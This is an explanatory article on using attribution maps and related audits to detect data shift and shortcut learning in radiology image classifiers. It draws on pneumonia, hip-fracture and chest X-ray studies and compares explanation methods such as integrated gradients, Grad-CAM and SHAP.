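# Using explanations to detect data shift in radiology AI

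## Data shift in radiology and what an explanation can show about it

Radiology AI is software that analyses medical images such as chest X-rays, mammograms, and CT and MRI scans. Much of it consists of classifiers, which take an image and return a probability that the patient has some disease. By June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 950 medical AI devices, 723 of them for radiology, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a review that has not yet been peer reviewed. Of the 717 radiology devices with available documentation, only 33 had been tested prospectively, meaning on patients recruited after the study began.

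A classifier can work well at the hospital that supplied its training images and badly at another. Researchers blame much of this on data shift, a difference in distribution between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Some propose detecting the problem early with explanations, especially attribution maps (also called saliency maps or heat maps), which score each pixel or region of an image by how much it contributed to the model's output.

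### Why a held-out test misses the problem

A developer starts with a large set of images, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". In large collections, software often extracts the label from the radiologist's written report. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network run by Indiana University. As is common, they split the patients into groups, using 70% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing.

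Their model was a convolutional neural network, a stack of adjustable image filters, with about seven million parameters. It had already been trained on everyday photographs. For each training film, the network produced a probability, a loss function measured the difference between that probability and the label, and the training program adjusted the parameters to reduce the difference. The team used the tuning films to decide when to stop training. They then ran a held-out test, scoring the model on the test films, which had played no part in training. The usual score is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

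Testing a model on held-out images guards against memorisation but not much else, because those images come from the same scanners as the training images, with the same protocols, reporting habits and patient selection.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates shortcut learning with a toy problem. The researchers trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes around. It had learned position and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons were smaller. No test drawn from the same source as the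 training data could have shown whether the network used shape, position or pixel count. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule that passes such tests but fails on different data a shortcut. In radiology, the term applies to any feature the model has learned to use that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

Performance alone can expose a shortcut only on data where the shortcut stops working. Researchers usually try to find such data with an external test, which evaluates the model on images from a source that contributed nothing to training. Zech and colleagues ran several of these tests. Their NIH model had an AUC of 0.750 on held-out NIH films and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and their Mount Sinai model had an AUC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH. Neither model did significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia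 cases, so those estimates are imprecise. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai films together had the highest internal AUC, 0.931 on held-out films from the two hospitals, but its AUC in Indiana was 0.815.

That gap fairly clearly arises because knowing the hospital helps predict the pneumonia label. About 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films carried that label, against 1.2% of the NIH films, so sorting films by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test. The hospital is also easy to recognise from the film, and a separate network trained for that task identified 99.95% of NIH test films correctly.

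Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the result. They built cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on held-out films and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the shortcut raised the held-out score to 0.899 and lowered the Indiana score to 0.641.

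### Five kinds of shift

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give data shift a formal definition. Let X be the image and Y the label. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each image occurs together with each label, and data shift is any situation in which outside factors make

P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_use(X, Y).

The definition covers changes in the images, in the labels, and in how the two are paired. Castro and colleagues add a third quantity, Z, for the patient's real anatomy, which the image captures imperfectly. They sort shifts by which part of the chain from patient to image to label has changed.

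In the table below, the prevalence and annotation examples come from the hospitals Zech and colleagues studied. The other examples come from *Translating AI to Clinical Practice* (Choi, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a teaching article for radiologists.

| Kind of shift | What differs | Radiology example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | P(Z), the anatomy of the patients, through age, sex, ancestry or habits | Prostate tumours show different spatial patterns in Black and White patients |
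| Prevalence | P(Y), how common the disease is | 34.2% of Mount Sinai films carry a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH |
| Acquisition | P(X given Z), how anatomy becomes an image | Some centres take prostate MRI with a coil in the rectum, which distorts the gland and alters image brightness |
| Annotation | P(Y given X), how people or software label the same image | Labelling software at Mount Sinai counted a film as positive if the report raised pneumonia as a possibility; the other sites were stricter |
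| Manifestation | P(Z given Y), how the disease appears in the body | Some patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease, have honeycomb-like changes on CT and others do not, in proportions that can vary between datasets |

Differences between hospitals rarely involve only one type of shift. Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate reflects both the looser labelling rule and sicker patients, many of them too unstable to leave the ward for an X-ray. *RadEdit* (2023), a paper on testing medical image models with edited images, defines acquisition shift broadly, including patient positioning and image markings as well as scanner and protocol.

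Castro and colleagues also ask which way causation runs between image and label. Their test is to imagine editing the image digitally before anyone labels it. If the label would change, as a hand-drawn tumour outline would, the image causes the label, and the shifts to look for are population and annotation shift. If the label would stay the same, as a biopsy result would, the disease causes the image, and the shifts to look for are prevalence and manifestation shift. Acquisition shift can occur in either case. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may have seen blood tests as well as the image.

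Identifying the type of shift matters because the remedies differ. If a team knows the new disease rate, it can correct for a pure prevalence shift by reweighting. It can reduce acquisition shift by aligning the images and normalising their brightness. Annotation shift may require new labels, and manifestation shift can't be corrected without strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance has changed.

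Explanations are most promising for detecting acquisition shift, because a scanner or a text marker leaves traces in the pixels of individual images, while a change in prevalence does not.

### The portable machine

Portable X-ray machines go to patients who can't easily travel to the radiology department, and those patients tend to be sicker. Zech and colleagues warned that a model could learn to treat the portable machine as a sign of pneumonia. They had found similar conditions at Mount Sinai, where the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable machines from different manufacturers, and the image archive stored the emergency films with inverted colours and distinctive text. A network separated the two departments' test films without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the differences only after going through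 images by hand.

Suppose a hospital supplies images of 1,000 patients with pneumonia and 1,000 without. It used a portable machine for 80% of the pneumonia patients and 20% of the others. Suppose also that a model has learned to recognize only the machine type, and predicts pneumonia whenever the machine is portable.

- It flags 800 of the 1,000 pneumonia patients, so its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it catches) is 80%.
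- It clears 800 of the 1,000 others, so its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) is also 80%.

A held-out test at the same hospital makes the model look decent, since it gives the same two figures, apart from chance variation. This is because the hospital also used the portable machine for 80% of one group and 20% of the other in the test set.

At a second hospital, each machine takes half the films in both groups, so machine type is unrelated to disease. The model now flags 500 of 1,000 pneumonia patients and clears 500 of 1,000 others. Its sensitivity and specificity are therefore both 50%, no better than chance. This can happen even if pneumonia and the patients' lungs are the same at both hospitals.

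With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the share of portable films is also identical. It is 1,000 out of 2,000 at both hospitals, and so is the share of patients the model flags. Someone who counted portable films, or watched how often the model raised a flag, would see no change at all while the model went from useful to useless. Only the pairing of machine and disease has moved. (With a different disease rate the counts would usually move too. If 10% of patients had pneumonia, the portable share would go from 26% to 50%.)

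A third hospital might follow the same habits as the first. The model would then score 80% in an external test there and pass, even though it still relied on the shortcut. Zech and colleagues make this point about chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects the tube may do well at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

Real networks seldom rely on a shortcut alone, so their scores fall less far. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with the same proportions on photographs of pets. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, then trained networks to tell dogs from cats. These networks had an AUC of 0.92 on test pictures with the same pattern and 0.79 on pictures where half of each class had the watermark. Networks trained with the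 watermark on half of each class scored 0.89 on that balanced test. Training on the uneven watermarks therefore lowered the first group's AUC on the balanced test by about 0.10, and the rest of their score came from having learned something about cats and dogs.

### Three questions that people run together

Saying that a model has a data shift problem can mean at least three things: the data have changed, the model depends on something that may change, or its performance has fallen. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a paper on monitoring chest X-ray models, makes a similar distinction between changes that a statistical test can detect, changes that affect information the classifier uses, and changes that worsen a particular measure of performance.

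None of the answers determines the others. The invented model depends on machine type at all three hospitals, and already did when it left the developer, before any data had changed, but its performance falls at only one of them. A hospital might also buy a scanner with a slightly different noise pattern. A statistical test would detect the change at once, but a model that ignores noise would perform as before.

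Detecting whether data have changed requires comparing two collections of data. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compared recent images with a reference set using the model's outputs and numerical summaries of the images. On batches of 250 mammography exams, comparing outputs caught only 25% of simulated scanner shifts, while comparing image summaries caught at least 80%, provided the network that produced the summaries had some training. Comparing outputs worked better for detecting changes in prevalence.

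A single attribution map can't show whether the data has shifted, because it describes one image and has nothing to be compared with. A large set of maps might, if the maps change on average over time or differ on average between sites. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network on NIH films and measured how strongly its maps concentrated on the chest. The maps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at NIH for five of six findings, and the same was true in Hanoi for four of ten. When they pooled all the findings, the change disappeared because the hospitals had different mixes of findings.

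**Does the model depend on something that may change?** Of the three questions, this is the only one that a single attribution map can provide direct evidence about. An attribution method takes a model and an image (some methods add a fixed set of reference images) and produces scores. If the scores are concentrated on the word "PORTABLE" in the corner of a film, there is reason to suspect the shortcut. Whether the association between portable machines and pneumonia will hold at the next hospital depends on how that hospital works, which someone has to check.

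Even for finding shortcuts, a saliency map is weak evidence. Each map explains one prediction, and *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that a shortcut the model uses regularly may not appear in every map. Experts therefore have to look through many maps, which *RoentMod* (2025), a paper on finding shortcuts with edited chest X-rays, describes as a drawback. A highlighted area can also mislead. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the maps highlighted the watermark whether or not it had been useful for telling dogs from cats.

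A model could be relying on traces of the hospital even when its explanation map highlights the area where a radiologist would look for pneumonia. Zech and colleagues divided each film into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough for the network to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty. These traces were spread over most of the image, so they could be present in that area too.

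Measuring whether performance has fallen requires correct labels for the new patients, and Castro and colleagues note that images in routine use arrive without them. A map can't replace those labels. The invented model produces the same map for a given portable film at both hospitals, even though four in five films from that machine belong to pneumonia patients at the first hospital and one in two at the second.

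Maps from real models sometimes weakly indicate whether a diagnosis is right, but this can depend on the hospital. Chapagai and colleagues tried to separate the convolutional network's correct positive findings from its wrong ones by how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. The AUC was 0.618 in Hanoi but 0.484, no better than guessing, at NIH.

Tracking map changes between hospitals doesn't replace the labels either. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, the convolutional network's AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, on the findings that both sites had labelled. In Hanoi, on a different set of shared findings, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because the Hanoi labels were cleaner. Yet at both Stanford and Hanoi, the maps had moved away from the chest for several findings and towards it for none.

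The apparent effect of data shift also depends on the performance measure. At Stanford, the network still ranked patients with oedema (fluid in the lungs) reasonably well, with an AUC above 0.82. But at the alarm threshold its developers had set on NIH data, its sensitivity for oedema dropped from 42.4% to 0.8%, meaning it missed nearly every case.

Researchers disagree about how far explanations can be trusted as a safeguard. Choi and colleagues recommend using them to detect and reduce failures from data shift when a team has no external data. But controlled experiments by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cast doubt on whether explanations help find a shortcut that nobody already suspects.

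## Finding which acquisition differences could mislead a model

If attribution maps are poor at revealing shortcuts that nobody suspects, an audit has to start with a list of possible shortcuts before anyone computes a map. A scanner, marker or scanning position belongs on the list if it both leaves some trace in the pixels and is associated with the label in the training data. Without that association, a model gains little by learning it.

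*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) calls these two properties utility and detectability. An auditor can measure utility by counting and detectability by training another model.

### Counting scanners against labels

Hospitals store most medical images in a standard format called DICOM. Each file has a header that records how the machine took the image, including the machine's maker and model and the date. These entries need some cleaning. For example, *Shape Over Intensity* (2026), a paper on detecting brain aneurysms, reads one file from each imaging series and merges variants of each manufacturer's name into groups such as Siemens and GE.

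The next step is to count the labels for each machine. The table below gives these counts for the training films of PadChest, a collection from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. The films came from machines made by Philips and Imaging Dynamics Company (IDC). The counts are from *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026).

| Maker | Films | Labelled pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | Labelled cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) |
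|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | 34,439 | 219 (0.64%) | 3,190 (9.3%) |
| IDC | 34,683 | 29 (0.08%) | 3,034 (8.7%) |

A Philips film is more than seven times as likely as an IDC film to carry the pneumothorax label, so a model could predict that label better by recognising the maker. Recognising the maker would give almost no help with cardiomegaly. The auditor has to repeat the count for every diagnosis, and for protocol, patient position, site and date. For example, Choi and colleagues obtained CT scans of patients with lung scarring from a hospital where staff normally scanned these patients face down, but often scanned the most severely ill on their backs. Position was therefore a clue to whether the disease was progressing.

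With many attributes, a single number for each makes them easier to rank. *Data AUDIT* (2023), a forerunner of the method by Drenkow and colleagues, defines utility as the amount of information that knowing an attribute gives about the label. The standard measure of this is mutual information,

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where A is the attribute, Y is the label and H is uncertainty in bits. Take the invented hospital that used its portable machine for 80% of the pneumonia patients and 20% of an equal number of others. Before anyone looks at the machine type, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the machine type leaves 0.72 bits, so the machine type is worth 0.28 bits.

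Drenkow and colleagues ranked attributes this way in a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, with cancer as the label. Year of collection, image height and image width ranked above age, sex and skin colour. Image size is unrelated to cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. It was still highly detectable after the researchers resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had a utility of zero. The researchers estimated that a model exploiting one of the top attributes could lose about 0.2 in AUC in the worst case. They also tested the method on clinical notes and intensive care records, but not on radiology images.

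Sometimes the suspected difference isn't recorded in the metadata. CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, has no labels for chest drains (also called chest tubes). *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a network on a subset with drain labels, then used it to label the rest. The network's AUC was only 0.84 on a test set of 60 images, so the study kept only the films with very high or very low drain scores.

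Automatic labels are worth checking by eye. Pedersen and colleagues used automatic drain labels for the NIH films without pneumothorax. They inspected five images and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain".

An auditor may also overlook an acquisition difference that could mislead the model. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a method that ranks the visual concepts a model uses. For a model asked to separate normal from abnormal CheXpert films, one of the top concepts was "wiring", which matched pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. The auditor can then add wiring to the features being counted. Looking through the images by hand, as Zech and colleagues did, requires fewer resources.

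### Training a model to recognise the scanner

To test whether an attribute such as the scanner or hospital can be detected in the images, the auditor trains a second model on the same images to predict that attribute instead of the disease. The second model's score on held-out patients measures how easily a network can detect the attribute.

The hospital classifier that Zech and colleagues trained in 2018 was an early and extreme case. It correctly identified nearly all the NIH films, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films and 95.6% of those from Indiana. To find which image features revealed the hospital, the researchers computed heat maps for individual films. For each of 49 regions, they subtracted the network's scores for the other two hospital systems from its NIH score, then subtracted the film's average so that only the most influential regions stood out. The maps highlighted a metal token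 that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right.

This heat map came from the network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital, and the token is a good clue for that task. The map has nevertheless become a standard illustration of a pneumonia model's failure. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, write that the model had learned to detect the token instead of lung disease. The pneumonia model plausibly used the token too, given how much pneumonia rates differed between hospitals, but the heat map is not evidence that it did.

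A year later, several of the same researchers extended the idea from hospitals to many of the details recorded with an X-ray. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip radiographs from 9,024 Mount Sinai patients. A network trained on everyday photographs converted each radiograph into 2,048 numbers, which the researchers condensed to ten. They then fitted simple models to those ten numbers to predict fracture, five facts about the patient and 14 about how the hospital handled the case.

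All 20 predictions beat chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for the scanner's maker and 0.79 for whether the doctor had ordered the film as a priority, compared with 0.78 for fracture. The scanner was also the largest source of variation between films, which clustered by scanner when the researchers plotted them.

Of the 19 patient and hospital variables, 15 were also associated with fracture, and the other four were associated with it on at least one machine. A model that used only the hospital variables predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, well above the image model's.

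### Why a readable scanner may still be harmless

These scanner and site classifiers are separate from the diagnostic model. A network trained to identify the scanner will use any trace of it, including traces that a network trained to find fractures may not use.

The difference is easy to see in a small example. Suppose a diagnostic network reduces each image to two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and its last layer computes the disease score

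w₁h₁ + w₂h₂.

Suppose also that changing the scanner adds 3 to h₂ and leaves h₁ unchanged. A second model could easily identify the scanner from h₂. But the disease score changes by 3w₂, so if training has set w₂ to zero, the scanner has no effect on the diagnosis, even though it can be identified from values inside the diagnostic model.

The engineered cohorts of Zech and colleagues support the same conclusion. The hospital should have been equally easy to identify from the films in all of them, but the model did worse in Indiana than on held-out films only when the two hospitals' pneumonia rates differed.

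Badgeley and colleagues tested more directly whether a model used the recorded variables, by changing the mix of patients in the test set. For each of 207 test films with a fracture, they picked a film without one from a patient who was as similar as possible on those variables. In this set, a model can't score well by recognising the variables, because they no longer predict fracture.

| How the researchers chose the films without a fracture | AUC for fracture |
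|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on all patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than guessing, so its apparent skill at finding fractures came mainly from the variables the researchers had balanced. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem.

The result may apply less to fracture models in general, partly because of this model's training data and inputs. Its training set included only 572 films with a fracture, and each film was reduced to ten numbers that captured the largest differences between films. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers, so they could hold little information about a thin fracture line.

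Badgeley and colleagues ran the same matching test on a hip fracture model that another group had built in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls, so it did not collapse as it had at Mount Sinai. The Adelaide model had about twice as many training films and a higher fracture rate, and it first cropped each film to the hip joint, which removes the corners where markers sit. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the test could have missed some dependence on unmatched variables.

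Some recent work still confuses a model's ability to detect an acquisition difference with its use of that difference to make predictions. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) cites Badgeley and colleagues for the claim that scanner identity predicts hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy, but the perfect score was for recognising the scanner.

### Probing the diagnostic model's features

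A third check examines the diagnostic model's internal features, the numbers its layers compute on the way to a diagnosis. The auditor freezes the model, runs images through it, collects the features from one layer, and trains a small classifier called a probe to predict the scanner from them. The probe is usually linear, so it only computes a weighted sum of the features. This check tests whether scanner differences could mislead the model more directly than a separate scanner classifier does, because later layers can't use traces of the scanner that are no longer in the features.

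Probes have a trap of their own. At the invented hospital, consider a perfect pneumonia detector that ignores the machine completely. A probe that guesses "portable" whenever the detector finds pneumonia will be right for 80% of the films, simply because the hospital used the portable machine for most of its pneumonia patients. The auditor can avoid this by probing the patients with pneumonia and those without separately. Cajas and colleagues write the condition for a suspected shortcut as

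I(E; A | Y) > 0,

where E stands for the features. In words, the features still carry information about the attribute among patients with the same label.

ShortKit-ML is open-source software that collects more than 20 ways of checking this condition. In their preprint, Cajas and colleagues first tried 12 of them on artificial features. When the groups did not differ, three of the 12 methods still reported a difference every time. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed these false positives but also made small differences hard to find, since only five methods responded to a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

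On features from real chest X-rays, linear probes could detect the patient's sex but not race. Other methods flagged both, and Cajas and colleagues conclude that the features contain information about race in a form that linear probes miss. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. Three of the methods always raise a flag, and of the remaining ten, only two detected race in one of the two collections and three or four in the other.

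They tested sex, age and race, not scanner or site, so these figures aren't success rates for acquisition shift. The practical lessons still apply. A failed linear probe doesn't rule out a problem in the model, and an auditor should run any detector on shuffled scanner labels to see how often it flags a difference that isn't there. Cajas and colleagues also say that finding an attribute in the features does not show that the model relies on it.

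Plotting the image features is quicker than probing them. *Shape Over Intensity* reduces its features to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and checks whether the points cluster by scanner. Visible clusters are a warning that the features differ between scanners, but overlap is weaker evidence that they don't, because they may differ along a direction that the plot leaves out.

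### Localised and diffuse suspects

Before turning to attribution maps, the auditor should sort the list of suspected differences by where each would appear in the image, because artefacts that cover much or all of the image tend to be faint in the maps. These diffuse artefacts include noise, overall contrast and two CT settings: the reconstruction kernel, a filter that trades sharpness against noise, and the slice thickness, which determines how much tissue the scanner averages into each image. Localised artefacts, which occupy one place, include text and side markers, tubes and wires, the black borders left by cropping or collimation, and the scanner table.

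Some researchers hope that probes can do the sorting. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, trained networks on images with artificial shortcuts and attached probes to successive layers. These probes predicted the disease, not the shortcut. The researchers measured each probe's confidence by how far its predicted probability f(x) lay from complete uncertainty:

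|f(x) − 0.5|.

A shortcut makes the task easier, so confidence should rise at the layer where the network picks it up. Noise spread over the whole image had its effect in early layers, and a red square in later ones.

Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern with real artefacts. They attached 17 probes to the image network of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. On NIH films, confidence about pneumothorax stayed low through the first 13 blocks of layers. In later blocks, among patients without pneumothorax, it was higher for those with a drain, which is consistent with a localised shortcut.

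On PadChest, confidence about pneumothorax jumped at the third block, which would fit a diffuse trace of the scanner. However, the IDC films also have an "R" marker in the corner, and Pedersen and colleagues could not tell which kind of shortcut they were seeing. The test set had only four IDC films with pneumothorax. The jump could also reflect how rare the label is. Only about 0.4% of PadChest films are labeled with pneumothorax, so a probe that always output a probability of 0.4%, whatever the image, would have a confidence of 0.496, close to the maximum of 0.5. For now, layer depth is at best a hint, and looking at the films is a safer way to sort the list of acquisition differences.

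The table below is an example of the finished list. The rates for drains and scanner makers come from Pedersen and colleagues, those for hospitals and departments from Zech and colleagues, and the entry on position from Choi and colleagues. The last column holds predictions to write down before computing any maps, assuming the model uses the suspected difference.

| Suspect | Kind | Association with the label | Expected appearance in a map |
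|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain, NIH test films | Localised | Pneumothorax label on 13.9% of films with a drain and 7.3% without, using partly unreliable drain labels | A line of high scores along the tube |
| Metal side marker, pooled NIH and Mount Sinai films | Localised | Helps identify the hospital; pneumonia label on 34.2% of films at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH | A spot in a corner, outside the body |
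| Department, Mount Sinai portable films | Both: distinctive text and inverted colours | Pneumonia label on 41.1% of ward films and 32.8% of emergency films | High scores on the text; no clear shape from the colours |
| Scanner maker, PadChest | Both: possible noise pattern and an "R" marker | Pneumothorax label on 0.64% of Philips films and 0.08% of IDC films | A spot on the marker, or faint scores across the film |
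| Lying face up, lung CT | Localised, if the model uses the table | More common among patients with severe symptoms | High scores along the scanner table |
| Reconstruction kernel or slice thickness, CT | Diffuse | Unknown until someone counts it from the headers | Faint, scattered scores, or a map that looks normal |

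## Computing an attribution map and checking the map itself

Testing those predictions requires computing maps, and what a map shows depends a good deal on the method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features identically. Methods can disagree like this without any of them containing a mistake, because they measure different quantities.

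All the methods below start with a trained network, an image x made of pixels x₁, x₂, …, and a score f(x). The score is usually the network's raw output for one diagnosis, before the final step converts it to a probability. Each method then assigns a number φᵢ to each pixel or region i.

### Input gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest map consists of input gradients:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The software runs the image through the network, takes the score for one diagnosis, and works backwards through the layers to find, for each pixel, how much that score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Many displays then drop the sign of these values, so the map doesn't distinguish pixels that support the diagnosis from pixels that count against it. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* notes this limitation.

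Gradients describe small changes only. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-pixel network,

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

A simple model might have one input pixel, x, and a score that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the pixel is the only reason the score is 1. A network could respond to the word "PORTABLE" in the same way. If the text is already easily clear enough to recognise, making it slightly brighter doesn't change the score, so the gradient map stays dark there.

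Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the maps:

φᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x + gₖ,

where g₁ to g_N are N separate draws of Gaussian noise. The usual noise level is 10–20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixels, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). The smoothing also works with other gradient-based methods, as the original paper, *SmoothGrad* (2017), showed. It doesn't remove all the noise, though, partly because some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) found noise from this source in almost every SmoothGrad map. For an auditor, a bigger worry is that noise this strong probably drowns out a scanner's own noise pattern, which is much fainter.

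### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. The auditor chooses a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of information. The software blends gradually from the baseline to the real image, computes the gradients at each blend, averages them, and multiplies by the total change in each pixel:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

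In the one-pixel example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the pixel changed by 2, so it gets an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the score. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The method takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per image.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black baseline for photographs, but it can distort attributions in radiology. Any pixel that matches the baseline gets zero attribution because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so the black border left by collimation gets none even if the model depends on it. A metal side marker can get too much attribution. A marker five times as bright as the tissue beside it gets five times the attribution for the same average gradient.

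Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average image, random training images and a blurred copy of the image itself. They show how much the choice matters with the function f = x₁x₂, where both inputs equal 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets an attribution of 1/2, but with (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct for their own baseline. Likewise, a baseline film from the same scanner already contains most of the scanner's traces, so these largely cancel out, and the auditor needs a baseline without them to see them.

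### Grad-CAM

For a radiologist who wants to know where a model is focusing, Grad-CAM is the natural first choice, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review published in August. It works on the network's last convolutional layer instead of on the pixels. That layer produces a set of feature maps A¹, A² and so on, each a small grid that shows where in the image some pattern occurs. The software computes how strongly the score depends on each feature map, averaged over the Z cells of the grid,

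αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

then adds the feature maps together with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Finally, it enlarges L to the size of the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) used networks in which the grid had 14 × 14 cells. On a film resized to 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, so a small marker beside the shoulder blends into the shoulder in the map. Each cell also draws on an area of the image much larger than the square it covers.

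Setting negative totals to zero can hide a shortcut completely. Suppose a model has learned to treat the NIH side marker as evidence against pneumonia. The marker lowers the pneumonia score, so the Grad-CAM map for pneumonia is blank at the marker. The auditor has to run Grad-CAM again on the negative of the score to find the shortcut.

### Occlusion and SHAP

Occlusion needs no gradients. The software covers one patch P of the image, runs the model again, and records how far the score falls:

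φ_P = f(x) − f(x with P covered).

An occlusion test covers part of the image with a patch, measures how the model's score changes, then moves the patch and repeats. The auditor has to choose what the patch is made of, such as grey, black or a blur. Any of these can look unlike anything in the training images, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection to tests that alter pixels.

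Occlusion can also miss a clue that appears in several places, like the hospital's traces in the NIH films. In an idealised example, 36 of a film's 49 regions contain these traces, and the score is 1 if any of the 36 is visible and 0 if all are covered. Covering one region at a time never changes the score, so the occlusion map is blank even though the score depends entirely on the traces.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) avoids this by covering many combinations of regions. It estimates the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players:

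φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here d is the number of regions, S runs over every set of regions that excludes region i, and v(S) is the model's score when only the regions in S are visible and a reference image fills the rest. This amounts to uncovering the regions one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in score when region i appears. In the idealised example, whichever of the 36 regions appears first gets all the credit. Each comes first equally often, so each gets 1/36, or about 0.03, which makes the map faint but not blank.

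Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating 2ᵈ combinations of d features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. An image divided into 49 regions would require more than 500 trillion. KernelSHAP therefore usually divides the image into a few dozen regions, samples combinations of them, and fits a weighted linear regression to the scores. GradientSHAP works on individual pixels and averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data.

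| Method | Question | Baseline | Finest detail | Acquisition effects it could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | Would the score change if this pixel became slightly brighter? | None | One pixel | Markers, text and tubes, unless the response has levelled off |
| SmoothGrad | The same, on average over noisy copies | None, but a noise level | One pixel, blurred | Markers, text and tubes; probably not scanner noise |
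| Integrated gradients | How much of the score's change from the baseline is due to this pixel? | An image | One pixel | Anything missing from the baseline; diffuse artefacts look faint |
| Grad-CAM | Where are the features that raise this score? | None | One grid cell | Larger localised artefacts that raise the score |
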